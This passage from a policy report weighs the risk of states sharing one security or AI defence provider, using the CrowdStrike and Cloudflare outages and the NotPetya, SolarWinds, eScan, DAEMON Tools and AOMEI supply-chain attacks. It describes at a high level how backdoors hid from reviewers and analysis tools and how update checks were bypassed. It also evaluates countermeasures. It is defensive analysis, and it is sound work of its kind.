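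Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it, but many of the others could no longer download the corrected file. The Falcon driver loads while Windows is starting so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. A crashed computer would restart, load the driver, read the bad file and crash again, often before it connected to the network. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to plug the machine into a wired network and restart it, since a cable connects faster than Wi-Fi and the corrected file might arrive before the next crash.

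If that failed, someone had to go to the machine. Microsoft's *KB5042421* describes how to hold down the power button and use the recovery menus to start Windows in safe mode, a stripped-down mode for repairs. The technician could then delete the bad file and restart the computer. Many companies also encrypt their disks, and an encrypted machine may require a recovery key first. Some organisations had trouble getting their keys because of the outage itself, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. Microsoft's *KB5042429* offered a tool that automated the steps, but someone still had to start each affected device from a USB stick or similar medium. Cloud servers were easier to fix because an administrator could attach the broken server's virtual disk to a working server and delete the file from there.

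CrowdStrike's engineers found and corrected the fault in 78 minutes, but the correction could not reach many of the machines that needed it. This limits the earlier argument for sharing a provider, that engineers need to diagnose a shared fault only once and the repair then works everywhere. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. If each had needed fifteen minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would have taken about 2.1 million hours. Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to the recovery (Microsoft, 2024), who would have needed almost eighteen days working around the clock to do the repairs alone. The true total was smaller because some machines recovered when restarted, but the customers' own staff still had to do most of the work.

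By 24 July, five days after the crash, more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online compared with the week before, and by 29 July about 99 percent were. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts the normal week-to-week variation at about 1 percent, so recovery was almost complete by 29 July. The 97 percent figure overstates how many of the crashed machines had recovered, because it also counts sensors on machines that never crashed. If a third of the machines had crashed, for example, 97 percent online would mean that about one in eleven of them was still down.

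Criminals took advantage of the wait. CrowdStrike warned of a fake recovery manual and a fake sensor update, both of which installed data-stealing programs. After an accident, customers are looking for repairs urgently and have less time to check their source.

### What the outage cost

The 8.5 million devices were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services. A provider's share of all computers is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do. The twenty states would want to know the provider's share of the machines in hospitals, banks and power companies.

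The insurance company Parametrix produced the most quoted estimate of the loss. Its *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* puts the direct cost to the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. One in four of these companies had a service disrupted, including every airline on the list, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) reports that average losses ranged from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. Health care lost the most of any sector, at $1.94 billion.

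Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers, so more than half of those customers seem to have avoided a disruption that Parametrix could detect. Some may have had few Windows machines online at the time, and others may have had enough working machines to keep operating.

Cappelletti points out that the $5.4 billion leaves out companies outside the United States, smaller American ones, and firms that suffered only because a supplier or customer was down. Such figures are also uncertain. For the worldwide insured loss, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expected between $300 million and $1 billion, while the rating agency Fitch expected roughly $5 billion to $9 billion. None of these totals shows how the damage was distributed across countries, which matters most for a provider that many states share.

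Victims may have trouble recovering their losses from the provider. Delta Air Lines was still cancelling flights five days after the crash and claimed losses of $500 million, but CrowdStrike said it was liable to Delta for less than $10 million. Cappelletti notes that software contracts often limit a customer's claim to about what it paid for the software. A state that signed such a contract would bear nearly all the cost of a bad update itself.

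The best measurements of the outage's effect on an essential service come from hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks on US hospitals. It repeatedly checks from outside whether a hospital's internet-facing computers respond. Immediately after the update, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, or 34 percent, showed disruptions. The researchers identified 1,098 affected services and judged 239 of them directly relevant to patients, including services for medical images, health records and fetal monitoring.

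Of these outages that Tully and colleagues timed, 58.1 percent ended within six hours and 7.8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. For one type of connection to patient records, the scans found 128 outages on the day of the crash, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before, so only a small share of the outages would have happened anyway.

The scans have other limits. They cannot show whether hospital staff found a way around the problem, and most of the hospitals used records software from one supplier, Epic. Tully and colleagues cite research that links unplanned loss of clinical systems to a higher risk of medical error, but they had no data on what happened to patients, so they could not tell whether the outage injured or killed anyone.

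### Why China was largely spared

People who favour several providers can point to China, which escaped the worst of the CrowdStrike outage. BBC's *How China swerved worst of global tech meltdown* says this was because few organisations there buy CrowdStrike's products. *Uncertainty in security* adds that Russia and Iran avoid American software for political reasons and suffered no direct impact.

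In China, the outage prevented guests from checking in at some Sheraton, Marriott and Hyatt hotels and disrupted some services at Hong Kong's airport. The Straits Times' *Tech Outage Leaves China Unscathed Showcasing Drive for Self-Sufficiency* cites an estimate by the Beijing security company Qi-Anxin that "tens of thousands" of devices in China had CrowdStrike installed. Even if all of them had crashed, they would have made up only about 1 percent of the devices that crashed worldwide.

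Some of these witnesses had a commercial interest. Qi-Anxin competes with CrowdStrike, and the South China Morning Post reports that it used the outage to recommend domestic suppliers. An executive at 360, another Chinese rival, credited the country's replacement of foreign technology in the state-run Global Times. But people with less at stake agreed that exposure was low. A manager in a Shanghai hospital's IT department said the outage had little effect on local medicine, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cybersecurity Stocks Soar After Global IT Outage*.

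China is a useful comparison because its computers were otherwise much like those that crashed. Windows still dominates the country's personal computer market, NBC Chicago reports, while companies typically buy their security products from Tencent, 360 and other domestic firms. Within China, Marriott and InterContinental hotels had trouble, but domestic chains without CrowdStrike did not. The local partner that runs Microsoft's services in China can't be the main reason the country was largely unaffected, although a security expert quoted by the BBC credited it, because that arrangement did not protect the Marriott hotels. Computers failed because they ran CrowdStrike, not simply because they ran Windows, which fits Schneier's point in 2010 about varied security software.

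The case does not show that China's own defences are diverse. If most Chinese companies rely on two or three domestic suppliers, a bad update from one of them could disrupt China as CrowdStrike's disrupted other countries, while leaving the rest of the world unaffected. Avoiding one outage also does not show that Chinese products stop attacks as well as CrowdStrike's do, and a country might accept an occasional crash in exchange for better protection the rest of the time. China also has a large security industry of its own, so a state that depends on a foreign provider because it cannot build its own defence could not copy China's approach.

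### The file behind Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's servers stand between a website and its visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program, and website owners can block requests based on the score. A configuration file lists the traits of a request, known as features, that the model considers, of which there are about 60. To keep up with attackers, Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network. Cloudflare's 2025 outage is a closer parallel to defensive AI than CrowdStrike's, even though the fault was in the list of features and not in anything the model had learned.

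Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of the outage on the day it happened, 18 November. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the access permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. The program that produced the feature file queried this database for a list of features without specifying which part of the database to search. Before the change, the program had access to only one set of tables. Afterward it could also read the underlying tables, which held the same data, so it listed features more than once.

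The file grew to more than 200 features. (Cloudflare also says it doubled in size, but doubling 60 features would give only 120.) To save time, the software on Cloudflare's servers reserved memory for at most 200 features, which had seemed like plenty. The newest version of the software could not handle a longer list and stopped with an error. Visitors began to see error pages at about 11:28, and within minutes a significant share of the Cloudflare customers monitored by ThousandEyes, a network-measurement company owned by Cisco, were returning errors. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) names X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected. A state that used a hosted defensive model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have had trouble reaching it that day because of the fault at Cloudflare.

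Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They were updating the database in stages, and only the updated parts produced a bad file, so every five minutes the network might receive either a good file or a bad one. It kept recovering and failing again, which was unusual for an internal fault at Cloudflare. The company had also recently seen a series of very large attacks that flooded networks with traffic. Then its public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought an attacker had targeted both. If a government's defences failed in this way during a crisis, officials might blame a foreign enemy before engineers found the internal fault.

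An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team was not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24, then sent out the last known good version and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Restarting the remaining services took until 17:06. The main outage lasted about three hours, and full recovery took a little under six.

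Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and both versions received the bad file. The new version returned errors, so visitors couldn't reach the websites. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked all visitors as bots. This affected only websites that used the scores to block bots, which would have turned away large numbers of real people.

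The old version stayed more available, and Cloudflare reduced the damage at 13:05 by moving two of its own services back to an earlier version. But the new version's errors were obvious, whereas a wrong score can look like a normal result. If the old version had given everyone the score of a human visitor, it would have let every bot through without any error message. Running two versions changed how the failure looked but couldn't prevent it, because both depended on the same file.

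### Why the CrowdStrike outage took longer to repair

Cloudflare's faulty files circulated for about three hours and CrowdStrike's for only 78 minutes, yet CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty file | Detection rules | Inputs to a machine-learning model |
| Where the fault struck | In the kernel of customers' computers | In software on Cloudflare's own servers |
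| Speed of spread | Millions of machines within 78 minutes | The whole network, with a new file every five minutes |
| Repair | Often by hand, one machine at a time | One good file sent out centrally, then restarts |
| Recovery | More than 97% of sensors online after five days | Most traffic after three hours, everything within six |
| Escape for customers | Delete the file from each machine | Send traffic around Cloudflare and lose its protection |

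CrowdStrike's software ran with high privileges on each computer, so one invalid memory read crashed Windows. Cloudflare had no such access to its customers' machines, but it could still take a website offline because all of the site's traffic passed through its servers. A defensive AI that filters a ministry's traffic from outside would have similar power, even if the ministry installed nothing.

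Recovery times differed mostly because of what each fault did to the update channel. CrowdStrike's file disabled the customer's machine, the last step in that channel, so the machine often could not receive the corrected file. Cloudflare's engineers still controlled their own servers and could repair them for everyone. The earlier example of the repair crews therefore fits an accident like CrowdStrike's, but it fits one like Cloudflare's poorly because the customer states would have needed almost no repair crews. All twenty governments would have had to wait for one company and could have done little to speed up the repair.

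From about 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, some of its customers began changing their internet addresses so that visitors went directly to their own servers. X did this at about 13:40 and its site became reachable again, though the delay in reaching it from Tokyo rose from 1.2 milliseconds to 112. The organisations that switched lost Cloudflare's bot detection, some for a day or longer. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, published a list of questions for these organisations, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone had a plan to undo them.

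Some customers could leave Cloudflare more easily than others. Most couldn't log in to its control panel for much of the outage, because the login page used another Cloudflare service that had failed. A customer that managed its addresses through that panel might have been unable to change them when it needed to. A state with a hosted defence should therefore keep a way to switch it off that doesn't depend on the provider.

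### How close either came to catastrophe

The CrowdStrike crash reached dozens of countries at once and disrupted hospitals, banks and emergency services in several of them, but it did not last long enough to be a catastrophe in the sense defined earlier. A hospital that could work on paper for two days would have outlasted about 92 percent of the outages that Tully and colleagues timed. The evidence for other countries is thinner. A patient who could not get a scan for six hours may have been seriously harmed, but there is no sign that whole countries went without hospital care, electricity or water until their reserves ran out.

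Cloudflare's outage was further from the threshold. It made many websites unreachable for an afternoon, but it left customers' own computers intact, and some customers could restore service themselves.

Cappelletti doubts that July 2024 was the worst case. He asks what would happen if a global failure had no quick fix, damaged devices beyond repair or caused blackouts by disrupting power plants. CrowdStrike's fault only made the sensor read memory it should not have, so the computers' files survived and technicians could restore a machine by deleting one file. If the update had erased disks, each organisation would have had to rebuild its machines from any backups the update had not reached. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when a successful cyberattack forces hospitals to use manual procedures, they do so for more than 24 days on average. By comparison, the median outage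 in the records systems that Tully and colleagues tracked lasted 5.1 hours. If an accident did as much damage as a cyberattack of that kind in all twenty states at once, the disruption would far outlast the backups in the repair-crew example.

A wider installation could have had a similar effect without permanent damage. CrowdStrike's customers could borrow staff and working computers from colleagues and suppliers whose machines had not crashed, since more than 99 percent of the world's Windows machines were still running. If the twenty states had put one product on nearly every computer in their hospitals, power companies and telephone networks, and an update had crashed them, technicians would have had to begin repairs without the systems they normally use to find machines, look up recovery keys and call one another.

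Cloudflare's recovery depended on its engineers being able to reach their own servers. Its control panel and login service had failed along with the traffic software. If the tools for sending out a good file had failed too, the three-hour repair could have taken days. Customers would then have had to choose between staying offline and running without the defence, and an attacker who was ready could have attacked those who ran without it.

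## Compromised updates: NotPetya, SolarWinds and eScan

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out their faulty files by mistake, but attackers have also taken over suppliers' updates. In 2017 attackers redirected the update server of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to spread the destructive program NotPetya. In 2020 the US company SolarWinds shipped network software containing a backdoor (a hidden way in for an intruder) that attackers had inserted while the company's machines were building the software. In January 2026 attackers took over a server that distributed updates for eScan, an Indian antivirus product and the only defensive product of the three.

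### NotPetya

Companies in Ukraine use the program M.E.Doc to deal with the tax system. Cisco Talos (2017), the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, estimated that 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used it. After the NotPetya attack, the program's maker let Cisco's specialists examine its systems. They found that someone had stolen an administrator's credentials and changed the update server's settings so that it forwarded customers' requests to a machine the attackers controlled.

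The attackers had begun preparing months earlier. ESET (2017), a Slovak security company, examined M.E.Doc's 2017 updates and found a backdoor in at least three, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. The backdoor collected the official identity number of every organisation whose accounts the program handled, so the attackers could tell whose network they had entered. It could also fetch and run any program they chose. It received instructions through the software's ordinary requests to M.E.Doc's own server, so a company monitoring its traffic would have seen only its accounting program checking for updates.

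On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to send NotPetya, which encrypted files and disks and demanded $300 from each victim. The ransom demand was a disguise, since the program left almost no way to recover the data. According to the server's logs, the redirection ran from 9:12 to 12:31 UTC, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside those hours. The attackers then restored the server's original settings. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

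Victims learned of this attack from their screens, but the backdoor had by then gone unreported for more than ten weeks.

An earlier attempt may have failed by luck. The attackers sent out a different ransomware program on 18 May, three days after the second backdoored update, but infected few machines. M.E.Doc had released a clean update on 17 May, and ESET hypothesizes that most users had installed it, unknowingly removing the backdoor. A customer who delayed every update by a week would have received neither this program nor NotPetya through M.E.Doc, because both times the attackers struck less than a week after the backdoored update came out. But that customer would still have had the backdoor from 22 May, when the 15 May update arrived, until the clean one arrived two days later, so attackers who expected such a delay could have waited.

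NotPetya infected systems in at least 65 countries, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), although Ukrainian organisations suffered 75 percent of the reported infections. Once it had infected one machine, it could spread to others on the same network without M.E.Doc, in four ways. Two used ordinary Windows administration tools, with the help of credentials collected from infected machines, and two exploited flaws in Windows. The shipping company Maersk had downloaded the M.E.Doc update to a server in its Ukrainian office, and NotPetya spread from there through the company's worldwide network in seven minutes.

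Microsoft had released a patch for both Windows flaws in March 2017, three months before the attack. This supports the second view, that a weak state is safer with one excellent provider, because a provider that kept every machine patched would have closed two of the four routes. The other two would have stayed open, because an administrator's credentials stolen from one machine also work on patched machines that trust them. Schneider called this a trust attack. It is unknown how much universal patching would have limited NotPetya's spread.

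The spread across borders is also a problem for the first view. The earlier comparison of one provider with five assumed that a provider's failure harms only its own customers. But if four states receive a destructive update, and their banks and ministries share networks with the other sixteen, the damage can reach states that chose a different provider. Dividing the market then helps only if the states also limit what machines in one country can do to machines in another. Talos similarly advised multinational companies to put systems with ties to Ukraine on a separate network and allow them only the access they need.

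Idaho National Laboratory repeats the usual estimate of the damage from NotPetya, $10 billion. That figure comes from a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, confirmed to the magazine Wired in 2018. The White House published no breakdown, so outsiders cannot check what the figure includes. Comparing it with Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage does not show which incident was worse, because Parametrix's estimate covers only the largest American companies.

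NotPetya came closer than either accident to meeting the earlier definition of a catastrophe, because it destroyed data and machines rather than just stopping machines from working. But most of the reported victims were in one country, Ukraine, and foreign specialists were available to help. Cisco had two specialists in Ukraine by the evening of 29 June and a third working from Britain.

### SolarWinds

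SolarWinds sells Orion, a program organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. An early account in Krebs on Security (2021) dated the first break-in to September 2019. SolarWinds later found that the attackers had been inside its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could add code to an Orion release. SolarWinds sent out the releases containing the backdoor between March and June 2020.

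According to Krebs on Security, the attackers planted a program in the build system, which turns source code into finished software. When a build started, the program replaced some of Orion's source files just before the system processed them, and it kept the added lines out of the build logs. The company's stored source code never changed, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

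SolarWinds then signed the result as it signed every release. The example in FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* bears a genuine SolarWinds signature dated 24 March 2020, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks. It then checked for security and analysis tools, did not proceed if it found certain ones, and disguised its messages as the reports Orion normally sends to its maker. A state that tested the update on a few machines for ten days would have seen no malicious activity.

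In December 2020, almost nine months after that signature, the American security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own network. It called the attackers' secrecy some of the best it had seen. In 2022 it attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. The company has an interest in a low figure, but it says US government bodies and other researchers reached similar ones. Some of the 18,000 never installed the file, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not receive commands. Of the customers whose servers were online, only a very small proportion showed any communication with the attackers' server.

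The attackers used a further program on networks they wanted to explore more deeply, and investigators found it at the US departments of Commerce, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, according to Krebs on Security. FireEye also found victims in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Several governments may therefore have lost secrets through one update, but the attackers are not known to have shut anything down.

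### Why the attackers spied on a few customers

The attackers could have done much more damage. FireEye's list of the backdoor's commands includes deleting files, restarting the machine and disabling system services. The attackers' restraint matters for the twenty states because the argument that a shared provider is a valuable target assumes a break-in there is worth more the more customers it reaches.

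For a spy, more victims also mean more chances of discovery. Suppose attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of being discovered in any network where they are active. If they work in n networks, the average time until the first discovery is 1,000/n months, which is ten months for 100 networks but less than two days for 18,000. One discovery is enough to ruin the whole operation because every victim has the same backdoor. FireEye published detection rules for it that any defender could use.

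Spying also takes skilled labour. FireEye found that the attackers often set up separate servers for each intrusion, and they chose addresses in the victim's own country to avoid attention. Few organisations have enough people to do this thousands of times. Wrecking the networks of American government departments would also have invited a much harsher response than reading their email.

Talos points out that the NotPetya attackers, by contrast, gave up the ability to run any program they liked at most Ukrainian businesses. It judged with moderate confidence that they were unlikely to have done so unless they already had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important targets by other means. Destruction doesn't require staying hidden for months, and three hours were enough for NotPetya.

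The SolarWinds pattern has since recurred. From 8 April 2026, the official installers of DAEMON Tools, a program for opening disk images, contained a backdoor and carried the developer's valid signature. *Popular DAEMON Tools software compromised* (2026), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports several thousand attempted infections in more than 100 countries, but further malicious programs on only about a dozen machines. The attack went unnoticed for about a month. According to The Hacker News' *DAEMON Tools Supply Chain Attack Compromises Official Installers with Malware* (2026), Kaspersky could not tell whether the attackers wanted secrets or were looking for large organisations to extort.

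A compromised update channel can give an attacker access to nearly every customer, though the attacker may prefer to use it against only a few. That preference is a poor safeguard. A government that has secretly entered a shared provider to collect intelligence already has most of what it would need for sabotage, and its reasons for restraint could disappear if a war began.

### eScan

On 20 January 2026, an update to eScan antivirus delivered malware to customers' computers. Attackers had gained access to one regional update server of MicroWorld Technologies, which makes eScan, and placed a malicious file there for those computers to download. The company has not explained how the attackers got in. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) calls attacks through security products' updates rare.

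The malware first attacked the antivirus product. It deleted some of eScan's files, set the scanner to ignore the main Windows and program folders, and blocked contact with eScan's update servers. It also changed the update date shown on the product's screen to a recent one. On Kaspersky's test machine, eScan's self-protection stopped one of these changes, but the product still could not update.

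MicroWorld therefore could not send its repair through the usual channel. Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that affected customers had to get a cleaning tool from technical support, and some had to install it by hand. The attackers had deliberately cut customers off from the repair, which CrowdStrike's bad file had done by accident. eScan's customers may also have taken longer than CrowdStrike's to notice the problem, because a machine without working protection looks much the same as a protected one.

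MicroWorld and outside researchers disagree about who found the attack. Morphisec, a security company, says it saw the malicious update on its customers' machines on 20 January, and Kaspersky writes that MicroWorld contained the attack after Morphisec informed it. MicroWorld told SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* that its own monitoring had caught the intrusion before anyone outside reported it. It also says it has no evidence that the attackers installed more malware or controlled machines remotely, which is compatible with the researchers' finding that the malware could fetch further programs.

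The sources also conflict on the file's signature, which affects what could have stopped the attack. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) repeats Morphisec's claim that the attackers had signed the file with a compromised eScan certificate. Kaspersky calls the signature "fake, invalid". *When Security Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), by Dream, another security company, offers a partial explanation: the file was linked to an eScan certificate but failed some checks, and its exact status remains uncertain. An automated test at ANY.RUN, a service that runs suspicious files in isolation, also flagged the certificate as untrusted.

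The evidence leans towards Kaspersky's account, though Dream's hesitation is a reason to keep the question open. A signature that names eScan but does not match the file would explain why one company saw an eScan certificate and another saw a forgery. Attackers can produce that mismatch by copying the signature from a genuine program. If that happened here, eScan's updater either did not check signatures or did not act on the result, and the attackers did not need the company's key.

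Malicious updates went out for about two hours. MicroWorld says they reached only a small subset of its customers, those whose machines collected updates from that group of servers during that time, but it gives no number (advisory quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). Kaspersky counted hundreds of machines with attempted infections, mainly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. It can count only machines that report to it, so the true total is probably higher. Morphisec says the attack targeted all Morphisec customers who ran eScan.

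The regional arrangement seems to have limited the spread, like the isolated segments that Nagaraj and Lee describe. But in eScan's case, a single region contained at least four countries. The arrangement also works only against an attacker who enters at the regional server. If SolarWinds had used five regional servers, all five would have distributed the same backdoor, because the attackers inserted it before the file reached any server.

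Although the attack was regional, MicroWorld took its global update system offline for more than eight hours, so customers everywhere went without new detection rules while the company made sure that its other servers were safe. A provider that discovers an intruder in one part of its update channel may have no better option. But if twenty states were under attack at that moment, the shutdown could harm them more than the malware in the compromised update.

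Attackers had already exploited a flaw in eScan in 2024 to install a backdoor and a cryptocurrency-mining program on organisations' computers, according to Help Net Security. People who favour one strong provider could reasonably ask whether a state would be safer with several companies if some of them had a record like eScan's.

### AOMEI and tampering that lasts minutes

Between April and July 2026, attackers altered files on the servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, for five to ten minutes at a time before restoring the originals. Help Net Security's *AOMEI Backupper servers hijacked for minutes at a time to push backdoor* (2026) lists three confirmed occasions, on 28 May, 16 July and 20 July. The known victims were in eleven countries and included universities, telecommunications companies and IT service providers.

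The attackers changed the instructions that AOMEI's software downloaded from the company. One file specified which package to download and its checksum, a short fingerprint for detecting changes. The attackers edited that file to include a checksum that matched their own package, so the check passed.

CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the company's sensor also gets both a detection file and the file's fingerprint from the company's cloud. The sensor accepts the connection only if the server presents the expected certificate, and it checks the fingerprint again before loading the file. These measures make it hard for someone between CrowdStrike and the customer, or on the customer's machine, to replace the file, but they don't protect against an intruder who can change both the file and the fingerprint inside the cloud. CrowdStrike wrote the article to answer claims about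 outsiders, and it may have internal controls that the article doesn't describe.

The AOMEI attack came to light through two customers' computers, which were unrelated and in different countries. On 28 May, ManageEngine's security software recorded that AOMEI's program had installed a remote-control tool on both. The software was set to record such events without blocking them, and one of the customers reported the matter on 7 June. AOMEI first suggested that someone had altered the files on their way to the customer. ManageEngine disagreed, because the two computers were on separate networks and had received the files over encrypted connections from AOMEI's own addresses. But when ManageEngine's researchers requested the files again, they received clean ones.

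They then watched the servers continuously and, on 16 July, caught a malicious version that disappeared within minutes. AOMEI replied that its first review had found no evidence of a breach. Researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant recorded another instance four days later. On 29 July, AOMEI said it had taken corrective action.

ilSoftware.it's *AOMEI Backupper compromesso* (2026) points out that a daily check, or one made after a complaint, can miss such tampering entirely. If an inspector looks at the server once a day at a random time, the chance of catching a ten-minute change is 10 in 1,440, or about 0.7 percent. For three such changes on different days it is still only about 2 percent.

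By the same arithmetic, an attacker who alters the update server for ten minutes reaches only about 0.7 percent of machines if each checks for updates once a day. A defensive product checks much more often. If the twenty states' machines checked for new rules every five minutes, a ten-minute change would reach every machine that was online, and the server would look clean again before anyone investigated.

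### Which safeguards would have worked

Providers can add several safeguards to an update channel. The table gives a judgement of how well each would have worked, assuming customers' machines refused every file that had not passed that safeguard's check.

| Safeguard | M.E.Doc | SolarWinds | eScan | AOMEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing, with the key kept away from the update server | Probably stops it | Fails | Stops it unless the attackers had the key | Stops it unless the attackers had the key |
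| Several independent signers | Probably stops it | Fails unless the signers rebuild the program | Stops it even if one key is stolen | Stops it even if one key is stolen |
| Reproducible builds | Probably stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it if the check covers the instruction files |
| Public log of releases | Blocks or exposes it | Records it as a normal release | Blocks or exposes it | Blocks or exposes it |
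| The Update Framework | Probably stops it | Fails | Stops it | Stops it |

**Code signing** protects against an attacker who controls a server but has neither the signing key nor another way to get a file signed. It has to cover every file that can make the product fetch or run something, not just programs. AOMEI's attackers altered a list of instructions and a file that controlled the product's pop-up notices.

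The entries for M.E.Doc include "probably" because the evidence of where the attackers made their changes is indirect. ESET thought they could hardly have written the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code, but they could have copied the source without altering the company's own version. ESET found eleven clean updates between the three bad ones, whereas code added to the company's source would normally remain in the next release. Talos also found that the server had redirected requests on 22 June, the day of the third backdoored update. Both facts suggest that the attackers swapped finished files at the server, and an enforced signature check would have caught the swap. If they changed the source or the build instead, M.E.Doc itself would have signed the backdoor.

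**Requiring several independent signers** protects against the theft of a key. Suppose a machine accepts an update only if three of five organisations have signed it, and each organisation has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its key to an attacker. If the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys in a year is about 1 in 100,000. Some of the signers could belong to the customer states, giving those states a say before an update leaves the provider as well as when it arrives.

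A second signature adds little protection if the signer only confirms that the file came from the provider. Five organisations could have signed SolarWinds' release in good faith, since it did come from SolarWinds' build system. Collecting three signatures also takes longer than collecting one, which is a serious drawback when a new attack is already spreading.

**Reproducible builds** would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor before release. Independent parties build the program from the same source code on their own machines and compare the results. The source at SolarWinds was clean, so an outside build would have lacked the backdoor and differed from the company's version. This check works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file. Build tools often insert the date or a folder's location, so programmers have to remove those differences first.

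SolarWinds adopted something similar after the attack. It now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of entering each environment unnoticed, and the chances are independent, the chance of entering all three unnoticed is 0.1 percent. If one administrator's password opens all three, the chance rises to 10 percent. SolarWinds also owns all three environments, so its customers must trust the company's account of the comparison.

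A security company may not want to show its source code to twenty governments that ask for an outside rebuild, because a leak would help attackers find ways around the product. One or two inspection bodies acceptable to all the states would be more realistic. Rebuilding suits ordinary programs better than AI models, since repeating a training run is expensive and may not produce identical weights.

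**A public log** would have made the AOMEI tampering much harder to hide. The provider enters the fingerprint of each release in a list that anyone can add to. Nobody can delete an entry unnoticed, because each new state of the list has a fingerprint computed from all the earlier entries, and removing one changes every fingerprint after it. Customers' machines install a file only if its fingerprint is in the log. Web browsers already use such logs to check the certificates that identify websites.

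Machines would then have rejected the malicious AOMEI package unless the attacker entered it in the log. That entry would have remained after the ten minutes were over, so AOMEI could have noticed a release it never made, even if ManageEngine's researchers had not observed the server delivering the package. Since the log contains only fingerprints, a defensive provider could publish it without revealing its detection rules.

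The log only helps if someone reads it, though, and discovering an entry the next morning doesn't undo an installation during the night. Independent observers must also compare their copies of the log, so that the provider cannot show one state a different version from the rest. In the SolarWinds case, the entry would have looked entirely normal, but it would have given anyone independently rebuilding the software a fixed record of what the company had released.

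**The Update Framework** is an open specification that combines some of these ideas. It divides authority among several keys, so the keys used to approve new files can stay offline. Providers can require more than one signature for important approvals. The distribution server holds only less powerful keys, including one for signing a short-lived statement of which version is current. If that statement expires and no new one arrives, the machine can detect that someone may be withholding updates. The machine also will not install a version older than the one it has.

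Under this framework, an intruder on eScan's regional server could not have approved a new file, and an alarm would have gone off if the server had silently stopped supplying updates. But malware running on the customer's machine with enough privilege can interfere with the alarm too, much as eScan's attackers changed the displayed date. And the framework would still have delivered SolarWinds' backdoored release, because SolarWinds' own staff and machines would have approved it.

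### Insiders, government orders and hosted models

These safeguards check where a file came from and whether it matches what the provider approved. CrowdStrike's faulty detection file of 2024 would have passed all of them. So would a harmful change by an employee who is allowed to edit the source code and persuades a colleague to accept it. Independent builders would reproduce the harmful program exactly, and the log would list it as an ordinary release.

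Somebody else has to inspect the contents, which is difficult even for experts who know they are looking for a backdoor. The attackers altered a 5-megabyte module of M.E.Doc, in an installation of about 1.5 gigabytes. ESET found the backdoor in that module but wrote that it could not at the time rule out others elsewhere in the program. A small state's technicians could hardly give a stronger assurance about an update they received an hour ago.

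A government could also order a provider under its authority to send a harmful update, or to stop sending useful ones. Signers in other countries would make a harmful update harder to send, if they inspect what they sign and their own governments don't cooperate with the order. A public log would make it risky to send one state a special version, because that version would either appear in the log or fail the check. Neither measure can make a provider keep sending useful updates.

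A state cannot apply most of these checks to a hosted model, because it installs no file to compare with a log or an independent build. The provider could publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, but the state would normally have to trust the provider's claim that those weights, with the approved instructions, produced the answer it received. Even a genuine fingerprint would not reveal whether someone had tampered with the model's training data.

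## How an AI model's update can fail without a crash

CrowdStrike's engineers could open their faulty file and find the rule that required a 21st value. An AI model's file holds billions of weights, and none of them on its own means "block this program". Engineers mainly learn what a new version does by running it on examples, so they know much less about how it will handle cases unlike the ones they tried.

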